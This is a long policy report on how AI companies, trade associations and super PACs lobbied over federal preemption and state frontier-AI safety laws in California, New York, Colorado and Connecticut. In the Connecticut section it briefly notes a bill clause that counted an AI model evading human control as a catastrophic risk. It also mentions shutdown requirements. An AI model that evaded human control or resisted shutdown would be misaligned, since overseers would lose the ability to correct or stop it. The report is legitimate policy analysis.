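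OpenAI's requests have focused more on a single rule. In August 2025 it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The European code is fairly demanding, so OpenAI was not simply asking for weak rules. But its March 2025 proposal had offered only voluntary cooperation in exchange for preemption of state laws, which suggests it was not seeking a single strict rule.

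In March 2025 comments to the White House, Google supported preempting state laws on frontier models. It also objected to overly broad disclosure rules and argued that a deployer is often better placed than a developer to understand the risks of a particular use. The last two positions concern the content of the law and would shift some duties from companies like Google to their customers.

Microsoft asked for federal licensing of powerful models in 2023, a stricter rule than any state has adopted. But in June 2025, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft lobbyists were among those urging the Senate to pass the moratorium on state regulation. That same month, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, warned that such a ban would hold the field back. If positions conflict within one company, an association of dozens will have trouble representing its members accurately.

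Meta has been the most openly opposed to strict rules, even uniform ones. The European code, published in July 2025, gives developers a single way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act across the whole bloc. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed it, although Google warned that it might slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta's refusal cannot have been about differences between countries' rules. The other companies' signatures are only modest evidence that they like strict rules, since the act binds them anyway.

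The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz mainly wants to keep government out of model development. Its December 2025 *Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* keeps the division of authority that Perault and Ramaswamy had proposed for the firm, and accepts only a light national transparency standard for developers. The firm invests in startups as well as large labs, and an audit that OpenAI could easily afford could use up the money a startup needs for its next hire. This may explain why the firm wants less regulation than some of the companies that regulation would cover.

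An association can take a position that none of its members holds. Suppose one member wants preemption with mandatory audits, another wants preemption with voluntary standards, and a third wants preemption and no federal duties at all. They agree only on preemption, so the association will probably ask for "a national framework" and stay vague about what goes in it. That may be why associations' statements tend to be much more specific about which state laws should go than about what should replace them.

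A member that cares enough about the missing part may leave. In January 2016 Campbell Soup quit the food industry's coalition against state labelling laws and began preparing to label its own products, according to Agri-Pulse's *Campbell lobbyist calls for industry to back GMO labeling*. The company said about three-quarters of those products contained genetically modified ingredients (Associated Press' *Food industry looks to Congress as GMO labeling law nears* (2016)), so it faced the same cost that worried its rivals. It had decided to support mandatory national labels, and Congress passed a version of them six months later. Anthropic's departure from ITI in 2026 looks similar, although the public dispute was over chip exports, not preemption.

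### The charge of regulatory capture

People on opposite sides of the AI debate accuse each other of regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Stigler's article is the standard reference for the idea, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in it.

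Critics of the trade associations share the AI Now Institute's fear of weak standards written by industry, and ITI's lobbying for voluntary standards gives that fear some support. The associations can fairly answer that asking Congress for a favorable law is ordinary politics, and that unions and safety groups do it too. In Representative Jay Obernolte's July 2026 announcement, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill. The critics' case would be stronger if Congress preempted state laws and put only voluntary standards in their place, and weaker if it required audits.

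David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, fears rules that are too strict. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the rush of state bills. He also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in December. On this view, large labs want expensive rules because they can afford to comply with them and new competitors can't.

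Sacks's charge rests on respectable economics. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, observed that even useful safety rules can favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Big drugmakers can bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking rules led many smaller banks to exit. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalize practices it already followed, so the law probably cost it less than it would cost a developer starting from nothing. Other leading figures, including Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, which is roughly what Stigler would expect of established companies.

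But parts of Amodei's plan would hurt the leading companies most. It includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would slow whichever company was ahead and give the others time to catch up. A market leader that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to request this.

The federal and state bills also exempt most small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, another cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it covered only a handful of companies and "not the startups." In 1971, Stigler noted a similar pattern in federal oil import quotas, which gave the smallest refineries 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Rules with high thresholds are unlikely to ruin a ten-person company, though they could still burden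 a well-funded challenger trying to become a frontier developer.

Neither side can prove a motive, and even a sincere safety proposal could protect Anthropic from competition. The power to block training runs is the provision most likely to do so. An official with broad discretion might readily approve an established lab with a long safety record but hesitate over a newcomer without one. Congress could reduce that advantage by publishing the approval criteria and setting a deadline for each decision, so that a newcomer that met the same safety standard would be approved just as quickly.

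## How the lobbying is done: access, information and election money

Companies that want a federal AI law disagree about what it should require, but they lobby for one in much the same ways. Their lobbyists meet officials, supply lawmakers with evidence and bill language, and oppose state bills. Since 2025, AI executives and investors have also spent heavily on elections.

### What federal lobbying reports show

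The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and associations that employ lobbyists to file a report every quarter. Each report gives the total spent on federal lobbying, names the lobbyists, and lists the subjects and bills they worked on and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used Anthropic's filing for the second quarter of 2026 to report that the company's lobbyists had worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and had met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department.

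The reports don't show which officials the lobbyists met, how much was spent on each subject, or whether the company supported or opposed a bill. A company that lists the FRONTIER Act could be trying to get it passed, weaken it or defeat it. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time on lobbying doesn't have to register, so a chief executive who visits a few senators each year usually won't appear. The federal reports also don't have to cover lobbying of state governments.

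Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, compiled these totals for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Their half-year totals were therefore about $3.6 million and $2.2 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the six companies in the table employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

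Trade associations file their own reports, which are even harder to interpret. The US Chamber of Commerce reports tens of millions of dollars a year, but that covers taxes, trade and its members' other concerns. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. Because the reports don't split spending by subject, any such figure depends on how the analyst counts contracts that only partly concern AI. "AI-related" can also include chip exports or data centers, so nobody outside the industry knows how much it spends on preemption.

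### Evidence, testimony and draft language

A congressional office has a few aides to cover every subject, and a lobbyist can offer them free expert help. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that much lobbying consists of such help. In their account, lobbyists mostly assist lawmakers who already agree with them, by doing research and other work that the lawmakers' staff have no time for. Lobbying therefore affects what these lawmakers get done more than it affects anyone's opinions.

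Some of this help is public, including OpenAI's and Google's comments to the White House, Sam Altman's Senate testimony, and commissioned and in-house studies. The studies are useful because a lawmaker can quote a headline number, such as CCIA's $600 billion, without having to defend the assumptions behind it.

Draft language is much harder to trace. A lobbyist may send an aide a proposed definition or a marked-up copy of a bill, and the aide may use all of it, some of it or none. The disclosure act exempts testimony and formal public comments, which anyone can read, from its definition of a lobbying contact. But it also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. If an aide asks a company how it would define "deployment," the reply arguably doesn't count as a contact, though it could affect a bill more than a hearing would.

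### The Austin trip

In late May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies, Shaw reported. The group included an aide to the majority whip, Tom Emmer, and senior counsels from the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI. The legislative directors of Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force, also went. Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft four days after the aides returned.

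The timing is weak evidence that the trip shaped the draft. At 269 pages, the draft must have been nearly finished before anyone left for Austin. The trip could have had more effect on what came afterwards, since committee counsels help prepare amendments and the aides from the other offices advise members on how to vote.

House ethics rules generally let an organization that employs lobbyists pay only for one-day trips, while a nonprofit that employs none can pay for longer ones. That may be why the institute sponsored the travel instead of ITI. Aides must also disclose the travel, so it is one of the few kinds of access that outsiders can trace to particular offices.

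Experimental evidence suggests that political money helps people get meetings. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the supporters were donors. Senior officials took part three to four times as often when they expected donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed votes, and it involved ordinary donors, so it is only suggestive about AI companies.

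### Work in the states

Many state legislatures have small staffs, so industry witnesses can supply much of what a committee hears about a technical bill. If the bill passes anyway, industry associations write to the governor to ask for a veto, since they then have to persuade only one person. Governors have vetoed California's SB 1047 and Virginia's high-risk AI bill.

The associations did both in Connecticut, where NetChoice called a new AI law redundant and CCIA objected that SB 5 would fragment the country's rules. These arguments sit awkwardly together, because a bill that only repeated existing law would do little to fragment anything. (They came from different associations, and a bill that broad can duplicate some rules and add others.)

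The warning about a patchwork is convenient for lobbyists because they can use it against any state's bill, whatever the bill requires. It is a good argument against a bill that differs needlessly from other states' laws. But if a tenth state copied a law that nine others already had, companies would face another filing and perhaps another regulator, with no new safety duty. A legislator can ask the lobbyist whether the association would drop its opposition if the bill matched an existing law. A refusal, like a refusal to support a strict federal rule, would suggest that the association objects to the duties themselves.

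Each state sets its own rules on lobbying disclosure, and the requirements differ. Calculating a national total for AI lobbying in the states would mean combining records from fifty systems.

### Leading the Future

Super PACs can spend without limit but can't coordinate their advertising with candidates, and they must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The largest AI network is Leading the Future, which wants a national framework that overrides state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in Molly White's tracker built from FEC records, the lead committee passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. Building the Future, which backs supporters of data centers, joined them late in the campaign. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns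 and doesn't have to name its donors.

Nearly all of the lead committee's $75.1 million came from two sources. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter attributes half of the firm's second $25 million to each of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some accounts therefore name the firm as the donor, and others name the two men.

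The network has announced much larger sums than the FEC records show. According to NOTUS, it said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and started 2026 with $70 million in cash, but the lead committee's filing shows $39.3 million on January 1. By April it was announcing more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The announced totals include the affiliated nonprofits and may include pledges. An expected second gift of $25 million from Brockman never arrived, and he told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give it (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026).

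The records of its spending have gaps too. The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks FEC disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

### Public First, Meta and other groups

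Public First, a rival network founded in response, wants stronger safeguards. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, runs the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart runs the Republican one, Defending Our Values.

Anthropic has given at least $20 million to Public First Action, the network's parent nonprofit, more than five times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted by WYSU (2026), that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards." The objection is to preemption on certain terms, not to a national law. Dario Amodei and Anthropic employees have also given more than $3 million directly to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public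 First*.

Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors, supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Anthropic barred the group from spending its gift on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, but a restricted gift can free up other money for campaign ads. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized the arrangement and noted that Leading the Future's nonprofit had not passed money to super PACs in the same way. So on this point the safety side has been less open than the industry network it opposes.

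**Meta** has its own committees and has concentrated on state politics. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, lists Forge the Future for state races in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois. It also lists a California committee and American Tech Excellence, which had $45 million, and describes both as dormant. The unspent $45 million can only have worked as a warning. Spending on state races may be sensible for a company that wants fewer state laws, because state legislators decide the bills that the industry calls a patchwork and a state race costs far less than a race for Congress.

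Smaller groups spent as well. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed several Republican Senate candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, supports stronger regulation.

### The races and their results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of that in 50 races, and Public First spent roughly $26 million. The amounts below come from the same trackers and from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

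| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.2 million against Alex Bores. Public First: $15.0 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $5.2 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Won the primary, lost to Don Davis (D) |
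| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $599,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Won the primary, lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and the June primary became a contest between the two networks. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, whom it had singled out, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that the other side had wanted to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion", but couldn't. Bores said the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

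Outside New York and South Carolina, Leading the Future spent an average of about $500,000 a race. It spent about $18.8 million on contests involving each party's candidates, though $8.2 million of the Democratic total went to attacking Bores. Spending on both parties is a reasonable strategy for a group that needs a federal law, because a preemption bill will probably need votes from both in the Senate.

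Both networks spent mostly in primaries. In late October, Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

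### What a win rate can show

Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Coin tosses would pick at least 10 winners in 18 even contests about 41 percent of the time.

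A committee can have a high win rate without changing any results. For example, a hypothetical committee might back 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its money had no effect, it should expect 43 wins out of 50, or 86 percent. To estimate the effect, an analyst would have to compare actual wins with the number forecast before the committee spent its money.

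The same caution applies to the early victories that Leading the Future publicized. In March its first three candidates won or were projected to win Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). One of them, Jessica Steinmann, had President Trump's endorsement, which may well have mattered more than $500,000 of advertising.

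Losses are just as hard to interpret. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats won both chambers in November and that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats hurt them more than their position on AI did. The wins are not a public mandate for preemption either. Fortune (2026) reported that during the Illinois primaries, the AI and crypto groups' ads mostly promised opposition to Trump and only occasionally alluded to the groups' industries.

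Money spent on a safe seat may still benefit the donor, because the candidate will be in Congress anyway and may remember who helped. Spending can also deter other politicians. A state legislator who saw $8.2 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. White argues that crypto's power in Congress rested largely on this kind of fear and that the losses have weakened it. That is plausible for AI too, but a win rate doesn't measure gratitude or fear. The best evidence would be votes and bill sponsorships after January 2027.

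Support from one side doesn't determine a member's position. Foushee's legislative director went on the industry's Austin trip, and Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Foushee's campaign.

### Studies of AI lobbying

The best-known academic study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), predates the super PACs. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how industry could capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned managing the information that reaches officials. The experts worried mainly about getting no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some policy goals too heavily.

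These numbers show which channels came up in the interviews, not how much influence each one has. Seventeen experts are enough to identify the channels but too few to rank them, and some methods go unnoticed even by experts. Still, the emphasis on agenda-setting fits the preemption debate quite well. Once lawmakers are debating how to replace differing state laws, the industry has won part of the argument, whichever bill they choose.

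Newer research mostly tracks money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The center wants to overturn the legal rules that allow unlimited election spending, and argues in its case study that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. But its total includes money from both OpenAI's president and Anthropic, who funded opposing campaigns, so at least some of the donors can't have got what they wanted.

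Contribution counts can show who tried to influence a law, but to find out whether they succeeded, a researcher has to compare what lobbyists asked for with successive versions of the bill and check who else wanted the same changes.

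## What lobbying changed in state bills

A bill can change in the way a company wanted for reasons unrelated to the company. A claim that lobbying changed a clause therefore needs a written request that predates the change and matches it. If the bill's sponsor also acknowledges the influence, it is documented. If the sponsor doesn't, but there is no better explanation for the change, the influence is likely. Otherwise it is unproven, though it may still have happened.

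This test is better at detecting the influence of groups that respond to a published bill than of groups that helped write it. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill and often help draft it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group, was one of three such sponsors of SB 1047. Comparing the bill's later versions therefore shows more of the companies' influence than of the safety groups', even though the safety groups had probably shaped the text that the companies were trying to change.

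### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol with tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. The state could have sued over a poor protocol before anyone was hurt.

In a letter to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) proposed that the state do less before a disaster, but that a developer share the liability if its weak protocol contributed to one. It argued that courts rightly don't blame a laptop maker when a terrorist uses its product to plan an attack, but that a developer can train a model to avoid helping. The committee amended the bill in mid-August. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was "halfway between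 our suggested version and the original bill."

| Anthropic's request | Bill in July 2024 | Bill after the August amendments | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency | Division would write safety guidance | No division, but another agency takes some of its powers | Documented, partly granted |
| Limit lawsuits brought before any harm | State could seek large penalties | Narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Documented, partly granted |
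| Make the quality of a protocol count in deciding liability | No such clause | Clause added | Documented |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours | Not changed as asked | Refused |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules and leave out contractors | Contractors covered | Not changed as asked | Refused |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Required | Required | Refused |

Wiener confirmed the connection, telling Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry." His wording suggests that other companies had complained too, so the changes can't be attributed to Anthropic alone. Wiener also said that he had made significant earlier changes for open-source developers, many of them small firms or academics, who release models for others to build on.

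The amendments did not win over the bill's main opponents. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had written to Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited legislators with improving the bill but still saw "substantial problems" in its basic design. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. The lobby's influence on the veto is unproven, since Newsom gave his own reason and members of Congress from his own party had also objected to the bill.

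Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed. It kept SB 1047's written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but dropped liability for catastrophic harm, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the yearly outside audit. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that had also sponsored SB 1047, backed the new bill, as did Anthropic. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress lobbied against it.

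SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and its whistleblower rules cover employees but not contractors. Both details match requests that Anthropic made in 2024 and did not get at the time. Anthropic probably influenced both. A general wish for a milder bill wouldn't explain the 15-day figure, although other companies may have asked for the same thing.

Lobbying has not been shown to have caused the larger deletions. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that SB 53 became law after significant changes "at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers," but it doesn't name a company or a clause. The governor's veto of the senator's earlier bill is at least as good an explanation, because it gave the senator a strong reason to write one the governor would sign. Anthropic, for one, had not asked for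 an end to liability in 2024, and its proposal that year centered on liability.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules in place of its own. SB 53 accepts federal standards only for incident reports, which is much less than OpenAI requested. Without a draft or statement linking that clause to the request, OpenAI's influence is also unproven.

### New York: the RAISE Act

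New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She had opened the negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, City & State reported. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she couldn't substitute California's text. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* traces what changed:

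| | Passed in June 2025 | California's SB 53 | Final New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a large developer | Over $100 million in computing costs | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
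| Transparency report with each new model | Not required | Required | Required |
| Ownership statement | Not required | Not required | Required |

Hochul herself influenced the bill. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, negotiated the return of the 72-hour deadline and a requirement that developers explain in detail how they handle risks. Hochul's text had asked how developers "approach" them.

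The industry's influence is harder to establish. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from technology companies. Gounardes accused "tech and venture capital" of trying to write their own safety laws, and Bores said that some in the industry had presented SB 53 as the most a state should require. But none of these accounts identifies a dated company request for a change such as lifting the ban on releasing dangerous models, and Hochul had a stated reason for wanting changes, so the industry's influence is unproven by the test above. That influence may well have been larger than the record shows, because a company that lobbies a governor in private leaves much less evidence than one that writes to a committee.

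The rewrite weakened the bill but also added the transparency report, which came from California's text and was missing from the June version. The revenue test, however, helps some young companies. City & State pointed out that a laboratory can raise billions in venture capital and have almost no revenue. The final law does not treat such a laboratory as large, though the sponsors' test might have covered it.

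### Colorado: two years of rewriting

When Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024, he worried about the state "going it alone," according to The Gazette (2026). Almost immediately afterward, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter that promised changes and cited the technology industry's concerns, as The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) recounts.

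Legislators tried and failed twice in 2025 to rewrite the act. During a special session that August, Rodriguez proposed joint and several liability, which would have let someone harmed by an AI system collect full damages from either its developer or its deployer. Industry leaders warned that this would drive AI development out of Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. A compromise began to fail the morning after it was reached, mostly over liability (Business Law Today, *Colorado’s AI Act*), and the legislature instead postponed the act to June 2026.

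Polis then convened a working group, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Business and technology groups often disagreed with civil rights and labor groups, but in March 2026 the members agreed unanimously on a draft. The bill that Rodriguez introduced in May, SB 26-189, was almost identical to it, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The main difference was the time a company gets to fix a violation before it faces penalties. The group had proposed 90 days, which Rodriguez likened to a "get-out-of-jail-free card." The bill allowed 60 days, and only until 2030.

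The working group's influence on the law is therefore documented, but the group included labor and consumer advocates. Two of its clauses can be traced further:

- **Liability.** The draft divided damages by each party's share of the fault and protected developers whose customers use a system in ways it wasn't meant for. This answers the industry's objection of August 2025, and the Chamber's president, Loren Furman, singled out the assignment of liability for praise in The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). Business influence is likely. (The evidence of the request is a news report and not a letter.)
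- **Appeals.** The 2024 act seemed to let people appeal AI decisions without limit. Some companies and educational institutions warned that appeals would take up most of their staff's time, and the draft offered human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable." Their influence is likely too, and it came from deployers, not only from technology companies.

Besides the duty of care and the impact assessments, the new law drops the 2024 act's risk management programs and reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Rodriguez told a Senate committee that the original act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent on AI policy. His statement and the 2024 letter document the industry's influence on the overall narrowing, though only in outline.

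Federal pressure is the main rival explanation. Rodriguez himself said the bill responded to the Trump administration's different direction on AI. The December 2025 executive order could have affected the working group's talks, but xAI's lawsuit came too late to affect the draft, which the group had agreed on before xAI sued in April 2026. Polis needed little persuading, since he had publicly supported the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

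Labor accepted the result. Kjersten Forseth of the AFL-CIO, speaking for a coalition of labor and consumer groups, called the bill "a good first step" and welcomed a path to hold developers accountable for discrimination. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it but told the House that it did "nowhere near enough." The group met largely in private, so it is unclear what concessions, if any, labor won there.

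### Connecticut: SB 5

Governor Ned Lamont's veto threat killed Connecticut's main AI bill in 2025. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, tried again in 2026 with SB 5. NetChoice (2026) asked Lamont to veto the bill, and CCIA did the same a day later, but he signed it. The act he signed differs from the committee bill that CCIA first opposed, and several of the differences match what the industry had requested.

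CCIA sent its objections on March 4 (CCIA, 2026). The Consumer Technology Association wrote to Maroney on April 6 to ask for narrower rules on AI companions (CTA, 2026). The table compares the committee bill with the signed act, both from the Connecticut General Assembly. For the earlier version of the companion rules, it relies on the associations' descriptions.

| Request | Before | After | Grade |
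|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA: the duty to act on a danger is undefined | A large developer that confirms an employee's warning must "immediately take action to eliminate such danger" | No such duty | Likely |
| CCIA: hourly notices that a companion is an AI annoy users | Hourly, for all users | Hourly for minors, every three hours for adults, or a notice that stays on screen | Likely, partly granted |
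| CTA: exclude business tools, standard assistants and teaching tools | Definition broad enough to cover them, according to CTA | Excludes many of them | Likely |
| CTA: drop the category of "operator" | Used | Used | Refused |
| None found | Catastrophic risk includes a model that evades human control | Evading control removed | Unproven |
| None found | Monthly updates to an employee who reports a danger | "Reasonable updates" | Unproven |

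The exclusions for companions are the closest match between what CTA requested and what changed in the bill. CTA asked for them on April 6, and the Senate replaced the bill's whole text on April 21. When CTA (2026) wrote to the House on April 29, it no longer asked for them. Maroney may instead have borrowed from California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, since several of the exclusions follow its wording closely. That would explain the language but not the timing. CTA also dropped its complaint about "operators" in the second letter, although the act still uses that term, so a dropped request doesn't prove that CTA got what it wanted.

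CT Mirror (2026) reported that the Senate added parts of two bills Lamont had backed, one on young people's use of social media and the other on a program for testing new AI products, apparently to win his support. This explains several additions to the bill better than it explains the deletions in the table.

The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) claims more credit. Its *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) says that it worked with lawmakers to confine the whistleblower rules to frontier developers, and lists capped penalties among the changes. But the General Assembly's committee bill already applied those rules only to frontier developers and capped the penalty at $1,000 per violation. CBIA may have won both points before the bill appeared, but it also has an obvious reason to overstate its success to its paying members. Its claim about enforcement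 fits the bill and the act better, because the committee bill let a state commissioner impose penalties and the act leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Even so, CBIA made the claim after the legislature had voted, so it doesn't establish that CBIA asked for the change before lawmakers made it.

The legislature passed the sections on hiring tools over CBIA's opposition. They state that an employer's use of such a tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. CT Mirror reported that the hiring provisions came partly from the legislature's labor committee. That makes union influence plausible, but proving it would require a dated request from a union.

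Parents and digital rights organizations also objected to Lamont's social media proposal, saying it would require age checks and intrude on family decisions, but the Senate added it anyway. NetChoice had made much the same complaint about age checks, so the industry and some of its usual critics agreed on this point.

### Do states copy one another?

When lobbyists warn that a bill will add to the patchwork of state laws, its sponsor can respond by copying a law that companies already have to follow. If enough sponsors do this, state laws will become more uniform even if Congress does not act.

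The best evidence is from New York, where Governor Hochul had much of the bill replaced with California's text. The record doesn't show that she did this for uniformity. In her memo she complained about vagueness, and California's law may have appealed to her mainly because it was milder and another large state had already passed it. The effect on companies is the same either way, but she would be likely to resist later departures from California's text only if she wanted uniformity.

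The evidence from Connecticut and Colorado is more mixed. Connecticut used California's thresholds for frontier developers from the start and later adopted its exclusions for chatbots. But some of the edits to SB 5 moved it away from California's law, which requires monthly updates to whistleblowers and counts evading control as a catastrophic risk. Colorado had no similar law in another state to copy in 2024, and it later became less of an outlier mostly by repealing the unusual parts of its original act. The exemptions in its new act resemble those in California's rules on automated decisions, as Arnold & Porter note, though California also lets consumers opt out.

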